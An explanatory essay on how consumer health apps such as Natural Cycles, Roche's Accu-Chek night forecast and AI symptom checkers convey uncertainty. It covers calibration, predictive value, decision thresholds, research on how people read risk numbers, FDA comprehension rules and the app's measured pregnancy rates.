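# Communicating uncertainty in consumer AI health predictions

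## What a health prediction must tell the person who acts on it

Consumer AI health predictions are estimates about a person's body that software gives to that person without a clinician involved. They come from contraceptive apps, glucose sensor apps, watches and phone cameras that screen for disease, symptom checkers, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. All of these predictions are sometimes wrong. Statisticians and doctors have long studied errors in hospital risk scores, and most of the vocabulary for judging consumer products comes from that work.

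Suppose a woman with diabetes looks at her phone one evening. Natural Cycles, an app sold as birth control, shows a green circle and the words "Not fertile". According to Natural Cycles' *What are Green Days?*, she can have sex without a condom on a green day. Her glucose app, from Roche's Accu-Chek brand, shows a yellow marker, which means her risk of low blood sugar tonight is high. She has also asked an AI assistant about a sore calf, and it replied that the calf can wait until Monday. She now has to decide whether to use a condom, whether to eat a snack before bed and whether to call a doctor, and nothing on the screen gives her a number. To decide well, she would need to know how likely each bad outcome is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

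### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the cases given probability p, the outcome occurs with frequency p. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the formal version, P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r for every r between 0 and 1, where S is the stated risk and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A single night can't show whether a 30% forecast of low glucose was right, because the forecast allows for either outcome, so checking calibration takes many nights. Here are 100 invented forecasts of low glucose, sorted by the probability the app stated in the evening.

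| Stated chance of a low | Nights | Nights with a low | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All nights | 100 | 30 | 30% |

These forecasts are calibrated, but an app that displayed "30%" every evening would be too, because lows came on 30 of the 100 nights. That 30% is the base rate (how common the event is in the group). Displaying it every evening would be useless to the woman, because it would never give her a reason to treat one night differently from another.

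The constant forecast has no discrimination, meaning that it does not separate nights with a low from nights without one. The usual measure of discrimination is the c statistic, also known as AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it in terms of pairs made up of one case with the event and one without. The c statistic is the share of these pairs in which the case with the event had the higher probability, with ties counted as half. The forecasts in the table score 0.81, and the constant forecast scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and the score is 0.14 for the table and 0.21 for the constant forecast.

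A model can discriminate well between patients with and without a disease and still give inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its c statistic, a measure of discrimination, was 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignancies than its probabilities implied. They point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the c statistic unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

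A risk score can be good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones and still lead to too many people being treated, because it overestimates their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had a c statistic, a measure of discrimination, of 0.771, and NICE Framingham had one of 0.776. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a cut-off at 20%, NICE Framingham selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Choosing on discrimination alone would therefore have favoured the worse score.

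A change of population is a common cause of poor calibration. A model developed where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rarer, and almost anyone can end up using a consumer app. Yet studies of machine-learning models across medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery.

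### What a flag is worth

Many products show no probability, only a flag or an alert. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both start from the truth about the person, which nobody knows when the alert goes off. The person with the alert wants to reason in the other direction, and for that she needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition:

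PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose 1,000 people use a screening app, 20 of them have the condition, and the app's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The app flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy. Of the 116 people who get an alert, then, about 16% are ill, and this share is the app's positive predictive value (PPV). Of the 884 who get no alert, 2 have the condition. The maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy to these users, even though about five in six of their alerts are false. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the condition, the same app would have a PPV of 69%.

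### When to act

Suppose the woman does get a trustworthy probability of a low tonight. Whether she should eat depends on what is at stake. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and B the net benefit of acting when the event is real. If the chance of the event is p, acting brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C, so it is worth doing when pB > (1 − p)C. Collecting the terms in p gives the decision threshold:

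act when p > C/(C + B)

The result goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where H is harm, and argue that it must account for the values of the person deciding. If we assume for simplicity that a snack always prevents a low, the right policy for the 100 nights depends entirely on how she weighs a prevented low against a needless snack.

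| Prevented low : needless snack | Threshold | Nights she eats | Lows prevented | Needless snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 : 1 | 20% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 19 : 1 | 5% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Someone who lives alone and has had a bad night-time low may well belong in the bottom row, while someone who has mild lows and is trying to lose weight may belong in the top one. Both choices are reasonable, even though the forecasts are the same.

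Specialists disagree as well. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries, asked how likely ovarian cancer must be to justify advanced surgery, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to 3 for every 2 necessary ones. One way to find a person's threshold is to ask them directly about this trade-off. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. This doctor has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

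A colour or an alarm gives the user a decision that someone else has already made. According to its help pages, the Natural Cycles app puts a buffer of red days before the predicted ovulation, and the buffer is smaller for customers who are trying to conceive than for those avoiding pregnancy. The same cycle history can therefore produce a red day for one woman and a green day for another. This is sensible because the two women want opposite outcomes, but the colour doesn't show either of them the probability of pregnancy. Natural Cycles does estimate that risk. *Comparing pregnancy risk in period-tracking methods and regulated digital contraception* describes an evaluation of each day's pregnancy risk, with safety margins added. The company's explanation for users, *What are Red and Green Days*, is less careful. In a single sentence, it describes the algorithm as "certain" that a green day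 is infertile, then allows that ovulation in the next five days may be only "unlikely".

Roche's night forecast works in a similar way. According to Accu-Chek's *How to use the Night Low Predict Feature*, green means an average risk of low glucose, yellow a higher than average risk and red a very high risk, but the forecast gives no percentages. An average risk could be 2% or 20%, and a cautious user might want a snack at 20%. Roche also sets the threshold for low glucose at 70 mg/dL, even if the user has chosen a different limit for her other alarms. The app sends notifications only when the risk is high or very high and the user has switched them on, so a user who receives none may have an average risk or may have forgotten to switch them on. Roche could evidently show more, because its two-hour glucose forecast includes the likelihood of going low, going high or staying in range, according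 to Roche Diabetes Care's *Data management* page.

Colours spare users arithmetic that few want to do at bedtime, and a cautious default probably serves many of them well. But it does so only as far as the consequences of a false alarm or a missed warning are similar for them to what the maker assumed, and users who cannot see the probability p cannot check whether the default suits them. It is even harder to say whose threshold applies to the sore calf. "It can wait until Monday" depends on the relative weights given to a wasted trip to the doctor and a missed blood clot, and quite possibly nobody chose those weights.

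### Three uncertainties that products blur

Even if a product showed a probability, it would be unclear what the number referred to. The woman with the green circle could be unsure whether today's answer is right, how often the method fails over years of use, or how well she follows it, and a probability for one of these is a poor guide to the others.

The reliability of today's prediction is the hardest to establish. Calibration is a property of groups, and *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes the risk among people who share a prediction from the risk among people who share the same characteristics. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% risk on 50 nights, but the true risk is 18% on the 25 nights that followed hard exercise and 2% on the other 25. The forecast would still be calibrated, but it would mislead the user on every one of those nights. Van Calster,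 McLernon and colleagues call calibration for every combination of characteristics a "utopic" goal. Reliability can also vary without the display showing it. Accu-Chek acknowledges that its night forecast is more accurate for the first half of the night, but yellow looks the same for both halves.

When a contraceptive app labels a fertile day infertile, the error is called a "wrong green day". *Advantages of determining the fertile window with the individualised Natural Cycles algorithm* (2019) counted these errors in 26,626 cycles from the app's users. With temperature readings alone, 0.14% of days were wrong green days, or about one every two years for each user. Adding hormone tests lowered the figure to 0.08%. Most of the errors fell where they do least harm. The chance of a wrong green day was 2.03% five days before ovulation and 0.31% on the day before it, when conception is most likely.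 These rates are encouraging but probably somewhat too low, because the study excluded every cycle in which a user became pregnant, including any pregnancies that wrong green days caused. It also relied on Natural Cycles' own algorithm to identify the true day of ovulation.

The long-run failure rate measures how many users become pregnant over a year. Natural Cycles gives its effectiveness as 93% with typical use and 98% with perfect use, or roughly 7 and 2 pregnancies among 100 women in a year. Neither figure is the chance of pregnancy from sex on one green day. The perfect-use figure also doesn't isolate the algorithm's mistakes, because couples who follow every instruction still rely on condoms on red days, and condoms sometimes break. A pregnancy from unprotected sex on a day that the app wrongly marked as infertile is called a method failure.

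Most of the difference between 2 and 7 comes from behaviour. Typical use includes mistakes and skipped protection, while perfect use follows the instructions every time. A woman who always uses a condom on red days can reasonably expect to do better than the typical figure, and one who often does not should expect to do worse. Behaviour affects the glucose forecast too. Accu-Chek warns that a forecast soon after a late dinner with an insulin dose will be imprecise, and that the prediction does not reflect a dinner high in fat and protein, which may raise glucose hours later. The assistant's advice about the calf depends on what the woman typed. If she left out last week's long flight, the advice may be wrong for her even if it is reasonable given what she described.

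### How such products reach the US market

In the United States, the evidence that a maker must produce before sale depends first on the product's intended use, the purpose the maker gives it. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, labels, advertising, design and the circumstances of distribution can all be evidence of that purpose. Some health software falls outside device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class II, the middle one, is commonly called moderate-risk, although FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes it as "moderate to high risk". Class II devices must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device, such as performance standards or particular warnings on the label. The maker of a new type of device, with no earlier equivalent on the market, can file a De Novo request. If the FDA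 grants it, the decision creates a legal category for that type of device, and later products can use the first one as their point of comparison (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request*). Those later products usually take the shorter route of 510(k) clearance, for which a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (FDA, *Overview of Device Regulation*). The FDA granted a De Novo request for the contraceptive app Natural Cycles in August 2018 (Mulero, *CDRH Classifies Software App for Contraception into Class II*, 2019), and in February 2021 it gave 510(k) clearance to a rival, Clue Birth Control, in the same category (FDA, 2021). The special controls for that category, in eCFR's *Obstetrical and Gynecological Therapeutic Devices*, require clinical testing of effectiveness, evidence that people can use the app correctly from the directions alone,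 and a statement that no contraceptive method is 100% effective, but they do not require the app to show the user a probability for the day.

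## How people read risk numbers, and rules that test whether they understand

A percentage beside the yellow glucose marker would help the woman who is wondering about a bedtime snack, if she understood it as the forecaster intended. Much of what psychologists know about how people interpret probabilities comes from studying weather forecasts, because weather services have given the public probabilities for decades.

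### A percentage of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. They offered three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, and rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct reading, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did. The Europeans preferred "30% of the time" and most often picked the correct reading as the least appropriate. A few people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expect rain.

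Familiarity with rain probabilities helped only slightly. Dutch forecasters had published them since 1975 and the Greek mass media did not report them, yet only a minority in each country interpreted them correctly. People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives did slightly better (a correlation of 0.2). Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the missing reference class, which is the set of events that a percentage counts. The Dutch weather service had added to the confusion with a table on its website that translated a 10–30% chance as both "almost none" and "almost nowhere". The New York figure may overstate how well Americans understand these forecasts, since it is based on only 103 people. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes psychologist Susan Joslyn's finding that many people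 take a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

The same confusion occurs in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When the psychiatrist began saying that three to five out of every 10 patients have such problems, people seemed more at ease. This is one doctor's anecdote, but app users could make the same mistake. A user could take a "30% chance of a low tonight" to mean low glucose for a third of the night, and "93% effective" could refer to days, to acts of sex or to women in a year.

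Misreading a forecast does not always lead to a bad decision. Survey respondents also said how likely rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast gave an average of 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 50.6% for those who thought it referred to area. The differences are small, perhaps because people learn from getting wet which percentages call for an umbrella, whatever they think the percentages mean. Users of a contraceptive app can't learn this way, because a woman who misjudges her risk may see no sign of the mistake for years, and may discover it only when she becomes pregnant.

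### What patients take "common" to mean

European medicine leaflets have tried replacing risk numbers with words on a large scale, which seems kinder to the reader. The European Union requires a leaflet listing the known side effects of every licensed medicine, and *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients* (Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who read the leaflet read this part most often. An EU guideline defined five terms for how often a side effect occurs: "very common" means in more than 10% of people, "common" 1% to 10%, "uncommon" 0.1% to 1%, "rare" 0.01% to 0.1%, and "very rare" less than 0.01%.

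Few patients know these definitions. In *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002), Berry, Knapp and Raynor reported four studies in which more than 750 people estimated the probability of a side effect from a description in words or in numbers. They found that the words led people to grossly overestimate the risk. The same group later gave people taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) either the official word or a number for two side effects, and asked how likely each one was.

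| Side effect | Official word and range | Average estimate after the word | Average estimate after a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | Common, 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | Rare, 0.01% to 0.1% | 18% | 2.1% |

The gaps are too large to dismiss, even though a few wild guesses can distort an average. After reading the word "rare", patients gave an average estimate for pancreatitis that was 180 times the top of the official range. Numbers lowered the estimates a great deal, but 2.1% is still about 20 times too high. The words also gave patients a worse opinion of the medicine. Someone who would refuse a drug if the chance of constipation exceeded 20% might well turn it down after reading "common", even if she would have accepted it had she known the official range.

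One explanation is that "common" has an ordinary meaning, and few people would call something common if it happened to 2 people in 100. Patients will keep using that meaning even if a regulator defines the word differently in a guideline. British officials have since recommended printing the word and the number together, which is the advice Knapp and colleagues set out to evaluate. Roche's night forecast is vaguer than the leaflets, because its phrase "higher than average risk" has no published range. The words an AI assistant uses, such as "probably" or "unlikely", have no official definition either.

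### Pregnancy risk in tables, counts and pictures

Contraception is one of the few fields in which researchers have run randomized trials of different ways to show the same risk. The results are more mixed than the advice people draw from them. A trial by Steiner and colleagues compared a table that grouped methods into categories of effectiveness, a table that gave the number of pregnancies for each method, and a table with both. On two questions about which method works better, women who saw only the categories had at least twice the odds of answering correctly as women who saw either of the other tables. But David and Akintomide report in *Presenting risk information in sexual and reproductive health care* that women grossly overestimated the risk of pregnancy unless their table contained numbers.

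David and Akintomide conclude that combining categories and numbers is best. The trial only partly supports this, because the combined table lacked the simple table's advantage when women had to compare methods. The better format seems to depend on the question. Categories quickly show a woman choosing between condoms and the pill which is more effective, but a woman who has already bought a contraceptive app needs the number to judge whether its failure rate is acceptable to her.

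In *Communicating contraceptive effectiveness*, Steiner, Trussell and colleagues (2006) randomized 900 women in India and Jamaica to one of three charts. Beforehand, 46% of the women knew that the pill is more effective than condoms, and 50% knew that intrauterine devices are more effective than injections, about what guessing would produce. Knowledge of both facts improved significantly with every chart, and no chart did better than another. The women found a chart that ranked the methods along a continuous line slightly easier to understand, and it was adopted in a global handbook for family planning providers. When people start out knowing so little, almost any clear display helps, and the format may matter less than designers think.

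People can also underestimate their own risk. *Effects of Two Educational Posters on Contraceptive Knowledge and Intentions* (2019) reported an online trial of 990 participants aged 18 to 44 who were sexually active and not trying to conceive. According to NEJM Journal Watch, only a quarter of them judged their chance of pregnancy accurately before they saw a poster, and most believed it was very low. Even among those using no contraception, 72% thought their chance was low. So women may overestimate how often contraceptives fail and still underestimate their own chance of becoming pregnant.

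Natural Cycles' typical-use figure can appear as "93% effective" or as "7 in 100 women become pregnant in a year". Both describe the same result, but David and Akintomide report that people have more confidence in a treatment when they hear about the gain than when they hear about the loss. They recommend giving both. "Effective" is also a problematic description of contraceptives because about 85 of 100 women who have regular sex without contraception become pregnant within a year, so using nothing would be "15% effective" on the same scale.

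Neither phrase helps people much in judging their risk over a longer period. If the yearly risk stayed at 7%, the chance of at least one pregnancy in n years would be 1 − 0.93ⁿ, which is about 20% after three years and 30% after five. Real failure rates tend to fall over time, because the women most likely to conceive drop out of the group early, so these figures are probably too high for people who have already used a method successfully. Someone who plans to rely on an app for five years could reasonably want a five-year figure, but few people would work one out from "93%".

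David and Akintomide conclude that most people understand counts of people, which this literature calls natural frequencies, better than probabilities with changing denominators. A reader given "1 in 14" and "1 in 50" has to compare fractions, and a hurried reader may think 1 in 50 is the bigger risk because 50 is the bigger number. Using the same denominator, as in "7 in 100" and "2 in 100", avoids this problem. Counts also make it easier to combine a test result with a base rate, as in the earlier screening example.

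An icon array shows the count as a grid of small figures, usually 100 to 1,000, with the affected ones in a different colour. For the contraceptive app, 7 of 100 figures would be coloured and 93 plain, so the reader would see the gain and the loss at once. Small risks are harder to draw. Natural Cycles' wrong green days made up 0.14% of days in the company's own study, so a grid of 1,000 days would contain only one or two.

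Relative risks can sound alarming even when the absolute risk is small. David and Akintomide cite a study of 22,908 insertions of intrauterine devices, in which the rate of pelvic infection was more than six times higher in the first 20 days than afterwards. The rate in those 20 days was 9.7 cases per 1,000 woman-years. Over 20 days, that is about one infection for every 1,900 women. A warning that gives only the relative risk leaves out the figure a woman needs for her decision.

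Patients can misunderstand risk information even when the wording is official. After a scare in 1995 about blood clots and the contraceptive pill, a British drug safety committee published untested text that it recommended for patient leaflets. Researchers later showed the text to 186 women. In the more educated group, less than 12% fully understood the absolute risks of taking the pill and of being pregnant, according to *Official warnings on thromboembolism risk with oral contraceptives fail to inform users*.

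Consumer software could do better than any leaflet by giving people figures about their own risk. David and Akintomide cite a review of people deciding about medical screening. Of those who received information about their own risk, 45.2% made an informed choice, compared with 20.2% of those who received general information. An app that already holds a user's temperature readings or glucose history could provide a personal figure, but it would help only if it were well calibrated.

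### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A maker might object that users will stop trusting a product that states how uncertain its predictions are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this idea. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a replication and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic, such as a change in unemployment. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a sentence saying the true value could be somewhat higher or lower.

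People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Readers seem to take a range as a sign that someone has measured how wrong the figure might be, while a remark such as "there is some uncertainty" leaves them to imagine the size of the error. Similarly, the statin patients thought worse of a medicine after reading words than after reading numbers.

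These experiments do not settle the matter for health predictions. Unemployment figures are imperfect measurements of something that already exists, while a prediction of tonight's glucose is about something that has not happened yet. The readers also had nothing at stake. Someone about to have sex without a condom might react more strongly to "7 in 100" than a news reader does to an error margin. That could be good, because she should trust a product's predictions less if they are too unreliable for her purpose.

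A range also helps more with a decision than a verbal hedge does. Suppose the woman with diabetes would eat a snack if the chance of a low exceeded 20%. She would eat if the forecast were 25–40% and skip the snack if it were 5–10%. A forecast of 10–40% wouldn't settle the question, but it would give her a reason to check her glucose again before she goes to sleep. "You may go low tonight" is compatible with all three forecasts, so it gives her very little help in deciding, though it protects the maker from the complaint that it gave no warning.

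### A 90% pass mark for genetic tests

For most consumer predictions, companies do not have to prove that users understand the result. Genetic risk tests are an exception in the United States. That exception grew out of a dispute over 23andMe, which sold a mail-order saliva kit with reports on more than 200 diseases and traits. In November 2013 the FDA sent the company a warning letter telling it to stop marketing the kit as a health product without authorization. Among other things, the agency feared that a woman with a false positive for a breast cancer gene might seek unnecessary surgery, and that customers might change their medication doses on their own.

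23andMe stopped offering health reports to new American customers, then brought them back one category at a time. In February 2015 the FDA authorized a carrier test, which tells prospective parents whether they could pass on a disease. FDA's *Classification of Autosomal Recessive Carrier Screening Gene Mutation Detection System* (2015) set out the requirements for the category. In April 2017 the agency authorized reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's disease. The FDA said a user study had found the instructions and reports easy to follow, according to RAPS (2017), a news service for regulatory professionals. In March 2018 the agency authorized a report on selected variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2, the best-known breast cancer genes.

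The special controls in FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) describe how the maker must run its comprehension study. Participants must resemble future customers, vary widely in age and education, and have no previous experience with the test or the company. The maker tests them before and after an educational module about genetic risk, limits their time, and randomly assigns them to different reports. A doctor or genetic counsellor must justify the choice of questions, so that the maker cannot simply leave out the hard ones.

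The questions cover five concepts: what the test is for, what its limitations are, what the results mean, what action is appropriate, and which other factors may affect the results. At least 90% of answers must be correct for each concept, although the FDA order adds that other criteria "may be acceptable depending on the concept being tested".

Even after a full pass, some people may misunderstand part of the prediction. If exactly 90% of people understand each of five concepts, the share who understand all five could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If mistakes on different concepts were unrelated, it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Guessing also raises scores. If every question had four options and people who did not know the answer guessed at random, a score of 90% would mean that about 87% knew it.

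The published results are mostly good. According to *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia*, a summary of the FDA file by the consultancy Innolitics, the 2017 study had 694 participants, and overall comprehension was above 90% for every concept. But the summary also gives a score of 73.3% for one version of the report on G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder that can cause anaemia. People may have been confused because the gene is on the X chromosome, so a single variant has different consequences for men and women. In response, 23andMe planned changes to its FAQ page.

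23andMe did not run a new study for the BRCA report, and the file behind the FDA decision cites the earlier one. Relying on that study is harder to defend than the G6PD score, because a woman who misreads a cancer report may ignore a real risk or feel safe without good reason, and the report covered only a few variants. FDA's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025), which wrote the requirements for this category into the federal code, requires a statement that more than 1,000 BRCA variants are known to increase cancer risk. It also requires makers to explain what a "no variants detected" result means, and it keeps the 90% pass mark.

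A separate study tested 23andMe's reports on how genes affect the response to drugs with 594 people. Between 89.9% and 97.0% of them understood the key concepts, according to Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Pharmacogenetic Reports*. However, 23andMe (2022) stated in a slide presentation that its studies consistently exceeded 90% on each concept. The shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point is trivial, but it suggests that the FDA did not treat 90% as a strict cutoff.

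The 2017 order also deals with the language of risk, in ways that would have helped the readers of European leaflets. "Increased risk" must have a similar definition in every report from the same maker. Where the data allow, the maker must publish a calculation of how far a result changes the risk:

R/(1 − R) = LR × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the risk before the test, R is the risk after it, and LR is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result points towards the disease. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a risk of 2% rises to about 6%, and a risk of 20% rises to about 43%. But this calculation belongs in a technical section on the company's website, and none of the five concepts requires a customer to know the size of her own risk. She could pass by knowing that her risk is higher than average and that she should talk to a doctor, without knowing whether that risk is 6% or 43%.

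The 2025 order also sets rules for verbal hedges. A BRCA report can state that a variant is "associated with increased risk" of another cancer only if professional guidelines and published studies agree. If the guidelines support the link but the studies are inconsistent, the wording must be "may be associated". The "may" describes the strength of the evidence, and the risk itself could be large or small. Like the definition of "common", this distinction is careful, but a maker would need to ask readers to find out whether they notice it.

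### Can buyers choose for themselves?

Someone who buys a nonprescription drug decides alone whether it is safe for her and then takes it, whereas a customer who reads a genetic report is supposed to take the report to a doctor. The FDA therefore expects companies that want to switch a drug from prescription to nonprescription sale to study more than comprehension.

| Type of study | What participants do | What it can show |
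|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Read the label and answer questions, often about invented people | Whether the text is clear |
| Self-selection | Read the label and decide whether the drug is right for them | Whether the right people would take it, judged against their medical details |
| Actual use | Take the drug at home, usually for weeks or months | Whether people follow the directions and stop when they should |

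People can do well in a label comprehension study and badly in a self-selection study. A man may correctly answer that an invented patient with kidney disease should not take a drug, and still choose it for himself because he has forgotten his own diagnosis or thinks it too mild to matter. Self-selection studies therefore recruit people who should not take the drug as well as people who could. Label comprehension has no single pass mark like the 90% for genetic tests. Companies set targets in advance, and by the same logic as the decision threshold, the target should be higher when a mistake would be more dangerous.

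Actual-use studies most closely reflect real life, but they depend heavily on what participants report. In 2023, Opill became the first daily contraceptive pill that Americans could buy without a prescription. In its actual-use study, about 30% of participants reported taking more tablets than they had received, and FDA reviewers could not tell how reliable the rest of the diaries were. The agency still approved the pill, after its outside advisers unanimously judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

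Until recently, a prescription drug could become nonprescription only if its label was enough to guide buyers. A December 2024 FDA rule lets a company propose an extra step, called an "additional condition for nonprescription use", such as a questionnaire in an app that customers must pass before they can buy the drug. The company must show that labelling alone would not ensure correct selection or use, and that the extra step would. It must also report failures of the condition after the drug goes on sale. The drug can stay available on prescription for people who do not pass.

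Under the rule, the customer no longer has to work out from a label how her age, blood pressure and other medicines combine, because the app does this. She still has to know her blood pressure and report it honestly, and a person who badly wants the drug can go back and change an answer. The app also applies a decision threshold chosen by its maker. Buyers still don't see that threshold, but the FDA has reviewed it, and most health apps have had no such review.

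### Months after the test

The FDA asks for comprehension studies of genetic reports to be done in a limited time, such as a single visit, so they measure what people understand shortly after reading. They don't measure what people remember six months later, or what they do when a result frightens them. The trials of contraceptive charts have the same limitation, because they mostly tested knowledge right after women saw the chart.

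The few trials that followed people for longer give reason for caution. In one, some women received structured counselling with a flipchart about contraceptive methods, and others received usual care. The two groups did not differ significantly in the methods they chose or in whether they were still using them three months later. Better information may still have helped some of the counselled women in ways the trial did not measure.

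Contraceptive apps are a clear example of the gap between knowing a rule and following it. Users are supposed to use protection on days the app marks red, and almost any user could pass a test on that. Following the rule for a year is harder, because it takes a condom, a willing partner and the same decision on every red day, including days when the user is tired or has been drinking. A comprehension test on the day of purchase would not predict how often she follows the rule.

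## Natural Cycles: failure rates, advertising and clearance of a contraceptive app

Measuring how often a contraceptive app fails requires following users and counting pregnancies. Natural Cycles, a Swedish company, has done this with tens of thousands of its customers, and American, Swedish and British authorities have examined its claims. Few consumer health predictions have such a long public record of failures, but several different failure rates have been published for the app.

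### From a temperature to a colour

A woman can conceive on about six days of her cycle: the day of ovulation and the five days before it, because sperm can survive that long. To locate these days, the app uses the dates of her periods and her temperature, which she takes when she wakes up or measures overnight with a ring or watch. Her resting temperature rises by about half a degree Fahrenheit around ovulation, according to FDA (2018). Once the app detects the rise, it can treat ovulation as past and, after a buffer, mark the remaining days green.

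The days before ovulation are harder to classify, because the temperature rise comes too late to give warning. Urine tests for luteinizing hormone (LH), which surges a day or two before ovulation, are also too late on their own, since sperm from sex several days earlier may still be alive. The app therefore has to predict ovulation from the woman's earlier cycles. According to *Scientific slide kit HCP website* (2018), a set of company slides for health professionals, the app gives a green day before ovulation only if the predicted date is far enough away to allow for sperm survival and for an error of at least three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, ovulation will come more than three standard deviations early about 0.1% of the time.

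Suppose the app expects a woman to ovulate on day 16, with a standard deviation of one day. Ovulation could come as early as day 13, and sperm from day 8 could survive until then, so her last green day is day 7. If her cycles vary more, with a standard deviation of two days, ovulation could come as early as day 10, and her last green day is day 4. Irregular cycles should therefore give her fewer green days but about the same risk, provided the app has estimated her irregularity correctly.

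New users get fewer green days while the app collects data on their cycles. The company told Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) that on average 38% of days are green in the first cycle, 47% in the second and 49% in the third. The 0.1% in the company's rule refers to the date of ovulation, not a woman's chance of pregnancy, which also depends on when she has sex and whether she uses a condom.

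### 475 pregnancies

The usual measure of contraceptive failure is the Pearl Index, which the biologist Raymond Pearl described in 1933. Mauck, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Contraceptive efficacy should primarily be measured using life table pregnancy rates*, give the formula:

Pearl Index = (pregnancies / woman-years of use) × 100

A hundred woman-years can come from 100 women who use a method for one year, or from 50 women who use it for two.

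The FDA's file on its August 2018 decision, which Innolitics has republished, describes 15,570 women aged 18 to 45 who registered in September or October 2017 and logged at least 20 data points. By the end of April 2018 they had used the app for a total of 7,353 woman-years and had 475 pregnancies:

(475 / 7,353) × 100 = 6.5

This is the typical-use Pearl Index, which counts every known pregnancy whatever its cause. The 95% confidence interval is 5.9 to 7.1.

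Another 109 women may have been pregnant. Some had left the study with their pregnancy status unknown, and others had a late period and persistently high temperatures but no confirmed pregnancy. Counting all of them gives 584 pregnancies and a worst-case Pearl Index of 7.9. The true figure is probably between 6.5 and 7.9, since it's unlikely that all or none of the 109 were pregnant.

The women used the app for an average of 0.47 years, or less than six months (7,353 woman-years divided by 15,570 women). The FDA's press announcement incorrectly gave the average as eight months, which was the length of the study. For most of these women, the yearly rate is therefore extrapolated from about half a year of use.

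None of the women lived in the United States; they came from 37 other countries, mainly Sweden. To show that the results would apply to Americans, the company compared Swedish users with American women who were using the app to conceive, and found similar cycles and temperatures. This is good evidence that the algorithm works for American women, but it doesn't show whether American couples use condoms on red days.

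The file also compares the Pearl Index of women who used the app in English (5.8) with that of all users (6.5), and calls the rates consistent. But 69% of all users were themselves English-language users. Excluding them leaves 180 pregnancies among 4,781 women and a Pearl Index of about 8. The two language groups therefore differed more than the file's comparison suggests, although the English-language group had the lower rate, which is the better result for American users.

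A woman's previous contraception mattered even more. The 3,779 women who had used hormonal contraception in the 60 days before they started had a Pearl Index of 8.6 (7.2 to 10.0), compared with 5.0 (4.3 to 5.7) for the 8,412 who had not used it for at least a year. In its *User Manual / Instructions for Use* (2019), Natural Cycles attributes the higher risk to women not yet being used to condoms or other barriers. This is plausible, because the FDA file reports that the algorithm performed stably in both groups, which suggests that the difference came mostly from behaviour.

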